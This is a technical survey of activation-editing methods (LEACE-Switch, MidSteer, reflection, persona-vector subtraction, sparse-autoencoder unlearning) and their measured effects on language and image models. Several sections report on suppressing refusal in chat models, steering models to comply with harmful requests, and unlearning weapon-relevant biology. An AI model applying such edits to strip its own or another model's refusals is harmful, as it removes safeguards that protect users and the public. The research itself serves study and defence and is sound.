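LEACE-Switch edits the activation so that it varies with the absence of the concept, 1 − z, exactly as the original varied with its presence, z. Of all edits of the form Ah + b that do this, it makes the smallest average squared change.

Gaintseva and colleagues proved the solution with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter way to see it. Write the edit as

h' = h − D(h − E[h])

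where D is a matrix, so that the average activation stays the same. The new covariance is Σxz − DΣxz. LEACE therefore needs DΣxz = Σxz, and LEACE-Switch needs DΣxz = 2Σxz. Doubling any matrix that meets the first condition gives one that meets the second, and it multiplies the average squared change by exactly four. The smallest possible switch must therefore be twice the smallest possible erasure. For a yes-or-no concept, if Σxx has an ordinary inverse,

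h' = h − 2[r·(h − E[h]) / (r·δ)]δ, where r = Σxx⁻¹δ

Replacing the 2 with β multiplies the covariance by 1 − β, just as the proportional formula multiplies the component along v by 1 − β. Plain reflection is the special case in which the activations have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction.

The two-dimensional example from the account of LEACE shows how much this assumption matters. LEACE maps (x1, x2) to (x2, x2) by subtracting x1 − x2 from the first entry. LEACE-Switch subtracts the same amount twice, which gives (2x2 − x1, x2). It moves the point (3, 2) to (1, 2), whereas plain reflection along the difference in means moves it to (−3, 2). The average squared change is 4 for LEACE-Switch and 8 for plain reflection.

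LEACE-Switch also keeps the covariance between the two entries at 1, while plain reflection changes it to −1. LEACE-Switch preserves covariance in general because it is a reflection in whitened coordinates, where every direction has the same variance. Later layers therefore receive activations with their usual covariance, even though the concept is inverted.

LEACE-Switch reflects about the overall average, so it swaps the two groups exactly only if they are the same size. Otherwise, the overall average lies closer to the larger group. In the number-line example, suppose that 90% of inputs are in the ordinary group, which averages 2, and 10% are in the trait group, which averages 6. The overall average is then 2.4, so reflection moves the trait group's average from 6 to −1.2, far past the neutral value of 2, and the ordinary group's only from 2 to 2.8. The edit reverses the covariance exactly,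 but if the trait is rare, it badly overshoots on the inputs it was meant to correct.

### Switching in one direction

An editor who wants motorcycles instead of horses does not usually want horses instead of motorcycles. Horses and motorcycles don't divide the world between them either, since most images contain neither, and the theorem behind LEACE-Switch assumes that every input belongs to one group or the other. *MidSteer* drops both requirements. It gives each concept its own label, z₁ for the source and z₂ for the target, and requires

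Cov(h', z₁) = Cov(h, z₂)

After the edit, activations vary with "horse" as they used to vary with "motorcycle". If s and t are the original covariances with the source and the target, and Σxx has an ordinary inverse, the smallest edit that does this is

h' = h + [r·(h − E[h]) / (r·s)](t − s), where r = Σxx⁻¹s

The fraction measures how much of the source concept the activation contains, and the edit moves the activation from source towards target by that amount. The formula becomes LEACE if t = 0 and LEACE-Switch if t = −s.

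Suppose the activations have mean zero, variance 1 in both directions and no correlation, with s = (1, 0) and t = (0, 1). The one-way edit moves a horse at (1, 0) to (0, 1). A motorcycle at (0, 1) has no horse component, so it stays where it is, as does an image at (0, 0) that has neither. A reflection that swaps the two concepts would instead move the motorcycle to (1, 0). Because the one-way edit puts the horse and the motorcycle at the same point, it can't be undone, unlike a reflection. It also isn't entirely one-way, because it moves an activation at (−1, 0), with less horse than average, to (0, −1), away from motorcycles.

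Gaintseva and colleagues tested all three edits on the image model SDXL. The table gives CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches a description. Here, a score of about 50 is typical for an object that isn't in the picture.

| Edit | Horse prompts: horse | Horse prompts: motorcycle | Motorcycle prompts: horse | Motorcycle prompts: motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 70.7 |
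| Plain reflection | 52.1 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 52.9 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 53.3 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 70.7 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well, but only MidSteer left pictures of motorcycles unchanged. Plain reflection also changed pictures of cows more than the other two methods, probably because cows and horses are similar.

The same thing happened with text. The researchers asked the language model Qwen2.5-14B for a short story about a motorcycle. With plain reflection, the model wrote about an old stallion named Max. With LEACE-Switch, it wrote about a man who had longed for horses until he met his first motorcycle. With MidSteer, it stayed on the subject, and when asked for a story about a horse, it wrote about a community of motorcycles living near a speedway.

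A more practical test switched toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. A classifier scored the toxicity of the model's responses to prompts that tend to provoke it, and a reward model scored their helpfulness. A judge model also rated, from 0 to 10, how well Llama still produced four unrelated concepts: sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics.

| Edit | β | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
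|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Plain steering | 3 | 0.369 | 0.102 | 8.45 |
| Plain steering | 5 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 3 | 0.344 | 0.117 | 8.47 |
| LEACE-Switch | 5 | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 3 | 0.309 | 0.117 | 8.50 |
| MidSteer | 5 | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

"Plain steering" here is the proportional formula. At β = 5 it made the model slightly more toxic, much less helpful and far worse at everything else, which looks like general damage rather than the opposite of toxicity. MidSteer at the same nominal strength reduced toxicity by about a quarter with no measurable damage. At β = 5 MidSteer changes the covariance with the source from s to 5t − 4s, so it also reverses the source and makes it four times as large. The difference in results must therefore come from the directions along which each method measures and moves, not simply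 from a gentler edit.

The edits that worked reduced toxicity, but no method made the model more helpful, so "switching toxicity to helpfulness" describes the aim better than the result. Helpfulness isn't really the opposite of toxicity, and a chat model may already be about as helpful as this kind of edit can make it.

When switching violence to peace in SDXL, MidSteer at β = 5 cut the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0 and raised the peace score from 71.8 to 94.0. Plain steering cut the violence score only to 20.8 but raised the peace score slightly more, to 96.5. LEACE-Switch cut the violence score to 28.2 and lowered the peace score to 54.5. MidSteer also changed the images the most, by a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images. This may not be a fault, because a thorough switch from violence to peace should change a picture a lot.

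### Reflecting refusal

In *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) compared projection and reflection as ways to suppress refusal in five open chat models, using directions found by INLP. Reflection moved the activations of harmful requests into the harmless cluster, while projection left them between the harmful and harmless clusters. Reflection suppressed refusal about as well as projecting out the difference in means, and projecting out the INLP directions consistently suppressed it less.

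Applying a plain reflection to every request would also move harmless requests into the harmful cluster, where the model might refuse them.

The geometry supports a more modest reading than Rocchetti and Ferrara's suggestion that models encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. For refusal, the "opposite" cluster consists of ordinary requests that the model answers, so reflection moved activations to where the trait is absent. Projection moved them to where a linear classifier can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. An activation that carries no information about whether a request is harmful need not resemble one from a plainly harmless request, and a model might reasonably respond to it with some caution.

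Projecting out the difference in means did suppress refusal, so the weaker result probably depends on the chosen directions and on where zero lies along them, as in Dang and Ngo's tests. The results also provide no evidence about recklessness, because reflection moved activations past the middle but only into the range of ordinary requests.

### Reflecting only the unwanted activations

Reflecting only the activations on the wrong side of the midpoint avoids swapping the two groups. With groups at 2 and 6, reflecting everything above the midpoint of 4 sends 6 to 2 and leaves 2 unchanged. The strongest activations still overshoot. For example, an input at 10 would go to −2, past the group at 2.

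*Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (Pham and Nguyen, 2024) uses this idea mainly to make language models more truthful. It trains a linear probe to separate the activations of true answers from those of false ones. The method leaves an activation alone if the probe classes it as true and otherwise reflects it across the probe's dividing plane. The plane has to pass through the origin, so the two groups need to lie on opposite sides of the origin along the probe's direction. This would fail on the number line, where both groups are positive, but activations have thousands of dimensions, so training the probe may find a better direction.

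The mirror image is only an intermediate step. A small neural network predicts how far each activation should turn, and the method rotates the original by that angle towards its mirror image. If γ is the angle between the original h and its mirror image h*, and θ is the predicted angle, the result is

h' = [sin(θ)h* + sin(γ − θ)h] / sin(γ)

When θ = γ, this is ordinary reflection. When θ is larger, the activation turns past its mirror image. The activation's length never changes. Pham and Nguyen wanted this because activations within a layer tend to have similar lengths, and edits that change those lengths too much can produce gibberish.

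They edited the five layers where the probe was most accurate and tested the models on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA.

| Model | Unedited | Full method | Without the predicted angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.6% | 51.8% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 52.3% | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.3% | 55.0% | 53.8% |

Reflection alone did almost nothing, and nearly all of the improvement came from the predicted angle. Pham and Nguyen don't report these angles alongside the scores, but the geometry may explain the result. Suppose an activation of length 10 has a component of −1 along the probe's direction. It lies about 6° from the plane, so its mirror image is about 11° away, with a component of 1. Rotating it by 40° instead would give a component of about 5.6, which might change the network's output even if the reflection didn't. The larger rotation would also shrink the rest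 of the activation by about 17%, since the length must stay the same.

The method also improved all three models' scores on tests of bias, ethics and toxicity. The largest gain was on simple ethical questions, where Llama 2's score rose from 21.7% to 60.9%. These percentages fit a test of just 23 questions, which would mean the model went from 5 right answers to 14.

Multiple-choice tests may also overstate the benefit of an edit that acts only on activations judged to be false. These tests count the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. If the probe classifies a false answer correctly and the edit then disrupts the model's processing of it, that answer may become less probable, leaving the true answer with the highest probability. The score would rise even if the model had become no more likely to write something true.

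## Negative steering and the size of the dose

Negative steering, h' = h − αv, moves inputs that never had the trait as far as those that did. The formula also has no fixed value of α that corresponds to full removal, whereas in the proportional formula any β above 1 goes beyond deletion. Subtracting the gap between the group averages suits an average input with the trait, but it overshoots neutral for a weaker one and falls short for a stronger one.

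### Length and angle

Subtracting a vector changes an activation's length as well as its direction. If c is the component along v, the new squared length is

‖h'‖² = ‖h‖² − 2αc + α²

The activation is shortest at α = c, where subtraction gives the same result as projection. At α = 2c, the activation is reflected and has its original length again, and beyond that it is longer than it was originally. If c is zero or negative, any subtraction lengthens it.

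In this example, an activation of length 10 has a component of 6 along v, so the rest of it has length 8. After the edit, the next part of the network rescales the activation to a standard length. The last column shows how large the rest is after that rescaling, compared with its size before the edit.

| Amount subtracted | Component along v | Length | Cosine with v | Everything else, after rescaling |
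|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 100% |
| 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 125% |
| 12 | −6 | 10 | −0.60 | 100% |
| 24 | −18 | 19.7 | −0.91 | 51% |
| 60 | −54 | 54.6 | −0.99 | 18% |

Subtraction changes only the activation's component along v, but a large dose makes that component much larger than the rest. As α grows, every activation ends up pointing in nearly the same direction, −v, whatever the text was about. This happens at a smaller α for inputs without the trait. Subtracting 12 along v from an activation of length 10 with no component in that direction gives a cosine of −0.77 with v, compared with −0.60 for the activation in the table.

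Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured the effects of length and angle separately. They used seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and difference-in-means directions for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Linear probes could read these concepts almost equally well from the original activations and from activations rescaled to length one. Probes that received only the length performed near chance, so the concepts seem to be encoded in the angle.

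The activation's length still affected the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva compared two edits that gave every token the same cosine with v. One rotated the activation and kept its length, while the other added enough of v to reach that cosine and let the length grow. For an activation that starts at right angles to v, reaching a cosine of 0.3 by addition lengthens it by 5%, but reaching 0.7 lengthens it by 40%. At high cosines, rotation raised perplexity much more than addition did and often lowered MMLU accuracy more. Lengthening the rotated activations by 20% at a cosine of 0.7 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the target concepts changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across all the lengths they tried.

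They suggest that a longer activation can hold more information besides the concept. But because of the rescaling, the next component of the network receives the same input at either length. The extra length can only matter afterwards, when later layers add their outputs to the activation and change it proportionally less. If strong steering makes those layers produce faulty outputs, a longer activation would dilute them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

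The evidence on length is also mixed. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same fixed amount to every token, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference. They steered only towards concepts, and length may matter mainly when an edit forces every token to the same steep angle. Even so, their results weaken the case for preserving length as a general safeguard, which was a reason CASteer used reflection and Householder Pseudo-Rotation used rotation.

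### The response as the dose grows

The belief-updating model of Bigelow and colleagues explains why a single dose can't suit every prompt. Their full formula also counts the examples of in-character answers in the prompt:

log-odds of the persona = am + b + kNʳ

Here m is the steering strength, which is negative for subtraction, and N is the number of examples. The exponent r is below 1, so each example adds less than the one before. The researchers fitted r and the other constants for each model and persona.

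If a subtraction lowers the chance of an in-character answer from 50% to about 2%, the same subtraction lowers a 98% chance only to 50%. A prompt with enough examples can raise the starting chance to 98%. A developer who chose the dose on short prompts could therefore find the trait coming back in long conversations, even though the edit hasn't changed.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the formula held only at strengths from −3 to 3 for psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas, and from −1.5 to 1.5 for two nihilistic ones. Beyond those limits, the share of in-character answers drifted towards 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples. The in-character answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model that answers at random, or always says "yes", scores 50%. Someone who kept increasing the subtraction might therefore see in-character answers disappear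 and then climb back towards 50% because the model was damaged, not because the trait had returned.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) measured how free-text answers change with steering strength. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, formatting habits and impressions of public figures, at strengths from 1 to 20. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Most behaviours grew stronger up to a low or moderate steering strength and then weakened. Coherence and relevance to the question fell across the whole range, approaching zero at the largest strengths.

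Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 when the researchers instead told the model how to behave. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, including doses nobody would use in practice, so they overstate how much a well-chosen dose lowers coherence and relevance.

Choosing a steering strength takes trial and error. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how well steering worked and the difference between examples with and without the behaviour. Using more examples helped, and vectors built from larger datasets worked best at higher strengths, perhaps because averaging over more examples removes more noise.

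All of these free-text tests added a vector. When a researcher adds a trait, the trait score falls if the text breaks down. The same curve would be harder to see with subtraction, because gibberish isn't sycophantic and so gets a low score, just as successful suppression does. A study of negative steering therefore has to measure text quality separately.

### Subtracting persona vectors

The best-known use of negative steering on character traits involves persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced in 2025. A model answers 20 questions under standing instructions meant to bring out a trait, such as malice, and again under instructions meant to suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of answers.

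The original experiments trained models on data that made them malicious, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts, then subtracted the matching vector while the models generated text. This reduced all three traits but also lowered MMLU scores. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) described subtraction at this stage as "prone to breaking the model". They prefer adding the vector during training, so that training pushes the model less towards the trait.

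Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, subtracted the sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three ordinary chat models that had received no such training. Trait scores started between 4% and 34% and fell below 6% in every case. Coherence stayed above 89% except when they subtracted three times the hallucination vector from Llama-3.1-8B, which reduced it to 40%. Each result comes from a single run.

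These scores can't show whether the models' behaviour overshot. The scale stops at zero, so a model that gives its honest opinion and a model that contradicts everything the user says could both score zero for sycophancy. Several starting scores were also so low that there was little to suppress. Subtracting three times the vector from a model that is barely sycophantic must push its activations far below neutral, and this test would not detect the consequences unless the text also became incoherent.

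*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compared adding and subtracting vectors for malice, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and chronic helplessness in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With subtraction, coherence began to fall once the dose exceeded what was needed to suppress the trait. With addition, coherence fell at smaller doses and more steeply. This held for all six traits in both models.

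This suggests that some range of doses can usually suppress a trait without ruining the text. Izawa and colleagues explain the difference by how far each edit takes the model from its usual output. Chat models normally write neutral prose and seldom malicious prose, so subtraction changes their output less. Part of the difference may come from the measure, though. The judge's definition of coherence included the absence of hallucinations, so adding the hallucination vector was bound to lower the score.

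As in Dang and Ngo's tests, MMLU scores barely reflected the damage. Except with the hallucination vector, steering changed them by at most 0.5%, even at strengths where the models could no longer write coherently. Scores on an instruction-following test declined modestly, but only after coherence had collapsed. Perplexity didn't reliably track coherence either. In Qwen, adding and subtracting the vectors worsened perplexity about equally, although adding them harmed the text much more.

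In the original persona-vector experiments, by contrast, steering did lower MMLU scores. Those experiments subtracted vectors from models that had already learned the trait in further training, which may explain some of the disagreement. It may also matter that Izawa and colleagues steered only the response tokens, since an answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter. The model would then have read the whole question unsteered, and errors could not have built up from one word to the next as they can in a paragraph.

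How well subtraction suppresses a trait also depends on where it is done. Izawa and colleagues found that three attention heads in one layer of each model contributed most of the persona vector there. They told the models to adopt a trait, then tried to suppress it by subtracting the vector from either the running total after the whole layer or the output of those three heads alone. They scored each method from 0 to 100 on how well it suppressed the trait while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Llama, the score was 40.7 for the running total and 100 for the three heads. For helplessness, the scores were 63.6 and 99.4.

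They also tried plain removal in Qwen, setting the output of these heads and a few others to zero. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU stayed stable. Removing the same number of random heads did not have this effect. This shows that a trait can sometimes be suppressed at its source without choosing a dose, although zeroing a head differs from deleting a concept direction because it also removes everything else in the head's output.

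### Invented facts in summaries

Summarising is a useful test of negative steering because the source text shows what the model should have written. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models as they summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, at strengths from −5 to 5 times the difference in means.

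With the smallest Llama model, unsteered summaries of news articles had an average sentiment of −0.08, close to neutral. Subtracting the vector for positive sentiment once lowered this to −0.30, and subtracting it twice lowered it to −0.55. Subtraction therefore overshot in behaviour by making near-neutral summaries negative. The vector came from contrasting positive texts with negative ones, which may be why subtracting it produced negativity rather than a lack of emotion.

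At strengths beyond 2 in either direction, quality fell substantially in all the models. They first began inventing facts that suited the steering. Positive steering sometimes added good news that wasn't in the article, and negative steering added bad news. Sentiment vectors led to invented facts more often than readability vectors did, presumably because simplifying a sentence doesn't require changing the facts. At still larger strengths, the models repeated words associated with the steering direction. Larger models withstood strong steering better.

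The invented facts are in one respect more worrying than the repetition, because they appear while the text still reads well. A judge that scores only fluency and consistency could rate such a summary highly. Automatic measures that compare a summary with a reference detected the decline, but Braun and colleagues caution that these measures can miss subtle factual errors.

Subtracting the toxicity vector had no measurable effect on toxicity because the summaries contained almost none to begin with. A low baseline also limited the effect Tang and colleagues could detect on sycophancy. A developer who subtracts a vector as a precaution from a model that rarely shows the trait gets little benefit on most inputs but still shifts every activation.

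### Effects on other behaviours

The harm can also affect behaviour nobody thought to measure. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, tested for this with 17 datasets covering harmful requests, hallucination, bias, reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to comply with harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, then measured the effects on the other behaviours.

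They call the side effects entanglement and calculate them as

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

The average covers the datasets outside the targeted area. Squaring the changes keeps gains from cancelling losses and gives large changes more weight, but the average can still obscure a large change in one dataset. If one of 16 scores falls by 40 points and the others don't change, entanglement is only 10.

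Social behaviours worsened most, by up to 76%. When a model was made to comply with harmful requests, it consistently became more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2% whatever the target.

Even the direction of other side effects was hard to predict. Steering against hallucinations that contradict the text in the prompt made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Reducing bias changed how often Gemma and Qwen hallucinated. In one setting, the edit acted only on inputs that resembled its target, but reducing hallucination in Llama still left the model more explicitly biased and partly compliant with harmful requests.

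Siu and colleagues also compared two removal edits, projection and the affine reset that Marshall and colleagues proposed, with three edits that add or subtract a fixed vector. When the goal was to make models comply with harmful requests, the removal edits produced 4.5 to 9.4 units of the intended effect per unit of entanglement. None of the fixed-vector edits reached 1, and some had the opposite of the intended effect.

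This result supports removal less strongly than it appears to, because both removal methods had been developed for refusal, which gave them an advantage. For reducing bias, a fixed-vector method had the best ratio in Gemma and Qwen, and projection had the best in Llama. For hallucination, no method did well across all three models. The best type of edit evidently depends on the behaviour, so results for refusal may not carry over to traits such as nervousness.

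The choice of direction also affected the results. By default, the researchers discarded directions that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this check, steering was sometimes more effective, but entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled.

### When removal is too weak

Sometimes deleting a concept does nothing and only a large negative dose has an effect. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* when they tried to make small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon.

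A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, has a strength that is zero when the feature is absent and positive when it is present. Zero is neutral by design, and a negative strength never occurs naturally.

Farrell and colleagues picked a feature in Gemma-2B that responds to text about evolution and adaptation. Its activation reached 10.88 on their biology questions and 2.6 on ordinary web text. They then changed the activation wherever the feature was active while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The correct answer was A.

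| Feature set to | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | No noticeable change, with more than 99% probability on A |
| −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | Probability begins moving from A to C |
| −18 to −20 | More than 99% probability on C |
| Below −20 | Answers stay about the same, but prediction of ordinary web text worsens |

The curve again starts flat and then steepens, and damage eventually appears, although the damage to web text was small in absolute terms and scores on unrelated questions held steady down to −30. The effective dose was very large. Moving the feature from its maximum of 10.88 to −20 subtracts nearly three times its full strength (β = 2.8). Where the feature is weaker, the same setting subtracts a much larger multiple of its strength.

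Unlike plain negative steering, this edit has no effect on tokens where the feature is absent, which reduces the harm to unrelated text. Multiplying the feature by a negative number instead produced similar unlearning but more side effects.

Farrell and colleagues don't establish why setting the feature to zero was too weak. The model may have stored the relevant knowledge in several features, so deleting one left enough to answer correctly. Later layers may also have compensated, as they do for deleted attention heads. In either case, the negative value works by opposing what the rest of the network still represents, so the required dose depends on how much of the concept the chosen feature missed.

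At −20, the model gave almost all its probability to a wrong answer, whereas a model that had lost the knowledge and had nothing else to go on would spread its probability over the four answers. When the researchers shuffled the options into all 24 possible orders, the edited model answered correctly in 5 of them, close to the 6 expected from guessing. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between destroying knowledge, which should lead to guessing, and replacing it with something false, which should lead to consistent wrong answers. They leave open which is easier or more desirable. Either might be enough to keep dangerous information from a user, but a confident falsehood is a poor result if the aim is to remove knowledge from the model.

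It's also unclear how much the particular direction mattered. In Gemma-2-2B, a later model, the researchers detected the biology features as usual but subtracted the directions of random features instead. Unlearning became much weaker and the side effects grew, so the biology directions did matter in that model. In the original Gemma-2B, however, random directions worked just as well. A large enough push, whatever its direction, may have disrupted the model whenever the text involved biology. Individual features chosen at random did worse on the bat question, either having no effect or causing large side effects, which is some evidence against that explanation.

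Using several features at once removed more knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, and 10 features worked better than 20 or 50 when judged by damage to web-text predictions. The edit did less damage to these predictions, for a similar amount of unlearning, than a method that retrains some of the model's weights to forget, but it did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography.

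## Is the negative of a direction the opposite concept?

Anyone who expects an inverted caution direction to make a model reckless is relying on four assumptions:

1. Caution has an opposite.
2. The opposite lies on the same line through activation space as caution, on the other side of the neutral value.
3. Later layers treat activations on that side as the opposite.
4. If adding a direction produces caution, taking that direction away removes it.

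All four assumptions hold well enough for singular and plural in BERT, where reflection made the model choose the wrong verb. But each can fail separately. If caution had no opposite, or the network represented recklessness somewhere else, a large negative edit might produce unrelated words, gibberish or no noticeable change. If the fourth assumption failed, the edit might not even remove the caution.

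### One-sided and two-sided concepts

Grammatical number is a two-sided concept, because a noun that isn't plural is nearly always singular. Mentioning a publisher is one-sided, because the minimum is not mentioning one at all.

| Concept | Its absence | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | Very rare | Singular |
| Mentions of a publisher | Text about anything else | None |
| Refusal | Answering the request | None, or perhaps offering harmful help unprompted |
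| Sycophancy | An honest opinion | Disagreeing for the sake of it |
| Caution | Ordinary judgement | Recklessness |

Unlike refusal, which has almost no opposite, sycophancy and caution each have an opposite, with a wide middle ground in between. An edit that removes sycophancy could therefore leave the model in that middle ground or push it through to the opposite.

Researchers partly determine what the negative of a direction represents when they choose which inputs to compare. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 pairs of answers, one sycophantic and one honest. Subtracting this vector should move a model towards honesty, because honest answers were the other side of the comparison. For the negative to represent contrarianism, the sycophantic answers would need to be compared with contrarian ones.

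Two directions with the same name can also have different opposites. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found one set of refusal directions by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and another by comparing refusals of harmless requests with helpful answers to the same requests. The opposite of refusal is a harmless request in the first contrast and a helpful answer in the second.

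Their template for generating test data shows how easily a trait's absence can be confused with its opposite. The template is for writing pairs of instructions, one to produce a trait and one to produce the opposing behaviour. For example, it pairs "witty" with "completely serious". But its grading scale, like the one Tang and colleagues used, stops at the trait's absence.

### Whether the opposite is on the same line

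Activations for a trait and for its opposite can differ from those for ordinary text in unrelated directions. Suppose a model's activations in two dimensions average (0, 0) on ordinary text, (4, 0) on cautious text and (0, 3) on reckless text. The cautious direction, measured from ordinary text, is (4, 0). Subtracting it from the ordinary average gives (−4, 0), which has no component in the reckless direction, (0, 3).

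Comparing cautious with reckless text gives (4, −3) instead. Subtracting that vector from an ordinary activation gives (−4, 3). The second number matches reckless text, but the first is −4, which isn't typical of any of the three groups. The model might act recklessly, or the −4 might disrupt it.

If reckless text averaged (−3, 0), both contrasts would give the same line. To check which case they are in, researchers can compute a third average, subtract the ordinary average from the cautious and reckless ones, and find the cosine of the angle between the two results. A cosine near −1 means the traits lie on opposite sides of one line, and a cosine near 0 means they lie on separate lines.

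Kelkar and colleagues tested a related question by steering models towards roles. They used role vectors from a general library, each representing how a model's activations differ when it plays a role rather than its default assistant. Three roles were critical (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) and three were conformist (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator). If agreeing and disagreeing were two ends of one line, steering towards the critical roles should make a model less sycophantic, and steering towards the conformist roles should make it more so.

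The experiment used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion, and measured the model's preference for the matching answer in log-odds. The critical roles reduced this preference in both models. Their average reduction was 68% as large as the purpose-built sycophancy vector's in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as large in Qwen 3 32B.

The conformist roles produced no matching increase. In Gemma, they raised the preference by an average of 0.03, whereas each critical role lowered it by roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Across three test runs, Peacekeeper had no significant effect, Pacifist had a significant effect in one run, and Collaborator had a small but significant effect in two.

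The evidence for this asymmetry comes only from Gemma. Qwen already chose the agreeing answer 84% of the time, which left little room for an increase. The pacifist vector made Qwen's text repeat in loops, and the tuning procedure resulted in steering away from the other two conformist roles, so they didn't test conformity. The conformist vectors also aren't the critical vectors with their signs reversed, so the experiment shows only that roles with opposite-sounding names need not have opposite effects. That is a weaker result than showing that a single vector works in only one direction.

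The geometry is further evidence that sycophancy does not vary along a single line. Every role vector was nearly at right angles to the sycophancy vector, with a cosine between −0.17 and 0.17. A model can therefore become less sycophantic when steered along a direction that barely overlaps with the sycophancy vector. Gemma became less sycophantic when steered towards two additional roles, Scientist and Contrarian, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from them, even from Contrarian.

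Kelkar and colleagues also checked whether reducing sycophancy had made Qwen contrarian. They gave it eight true claims and eight false ones. Qwen stated the correct fact all 16 times without steering, and did the same under each of the sycophancy, Skeptic and Judge vectors. Three answers under Devil's Advocate were too unclear to grade. The test was small and another AI model graded it, but it showed no sign of overshoot.

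### Unrelated features at opposite ends of a line

The negative of a concept's direction may represent something other than the opposite concept. Networks seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, and one way to fit them in is to place two concepts on the same line, in opposite directions.

Suppose one number x has to represent both publishing, with strength a, and debugging, with strength b. Neither strength is ever negative. The network can store

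x = a − b

A later layer can recover both strengths with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU(x) gives the strength of publishing and ReLU(−x) the strength of debugging. Text about publishing at strength 3 produces x = 3, so the layer recovers 3 for publishing and 0 for debugging. Text about debugging at strength 2 produces x = −2, so it recovers 0 for publishing and 2 for debugging. The scheme fails when both topics occur together. Text with both of these strengths produces x = 3 − 2 = 1, the same value as weak publishing and no debugging. If the topics seldom occur together, the network saves a dimension and rarely makes this error.

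Reflection would change the publishing text's value from 3 to −3, so the later layer would detect a strong debugging signal. If the network had stored nothing on the negative side and the layer only computed ReLU(x), it would output zero for every negative value, and reflection and projection would have the same effect. A true reversal requires a later layer that responds to −3 as the counterpart of 3, as BERT apparently does for grammatical number.

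*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) gives a real example involving a publishing concept in the model Steerling-8B. The model has a built-in dictionary in which each concept has its own vector. Just before the output, it adds the vectors of the concepts it detects to a remainder that the dictionary doesn't explain. A linear map then converts the sum into a score for every token.

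An edit at this point lowers the scores of some tokens and raises the scores of others, as in Dang and Ngo's formula. If one unit of the concept raises the score of "publisher" by 3 and lowers that of "problem" by 1, subtracting five units lowers "publisher" by 15 and raises "problem" by 5. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", the edit promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". Such words can dominate the text, so the researchers use a gate that doesn't edit negatively aligned tokens.

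The debugging term "breakpoints" could have a strongly negative alignment with publishing by chance, so it doesn't show that the model stored debugging in the opposite direction from publishing. Most tokens have nothing to do with publishing, so their alignment with it is probably close to zero. But in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a few would be strongly negative by chance. If the alignments followed a bell curve, the lowest would be more than four standard deviations below the average.

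Training probably did little to correct these accidents, because Steerling-8B multiplies each concept's vector by a weight between 0 and 1 and so never subtracts the publishing vector by itself. Negative steering does subtract it, which the concept dictionary never did in training.

Ordinary language models use both signs of a direction, according to several autumn 2026 studies of individual neurons in the component that processes each token separately. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector w by its own activation and adds the result to the running total (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). In many current models, that activation is the product of a gate and a second number that can be negative (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). A neuron can therefore add w in some contexts and −w in others.

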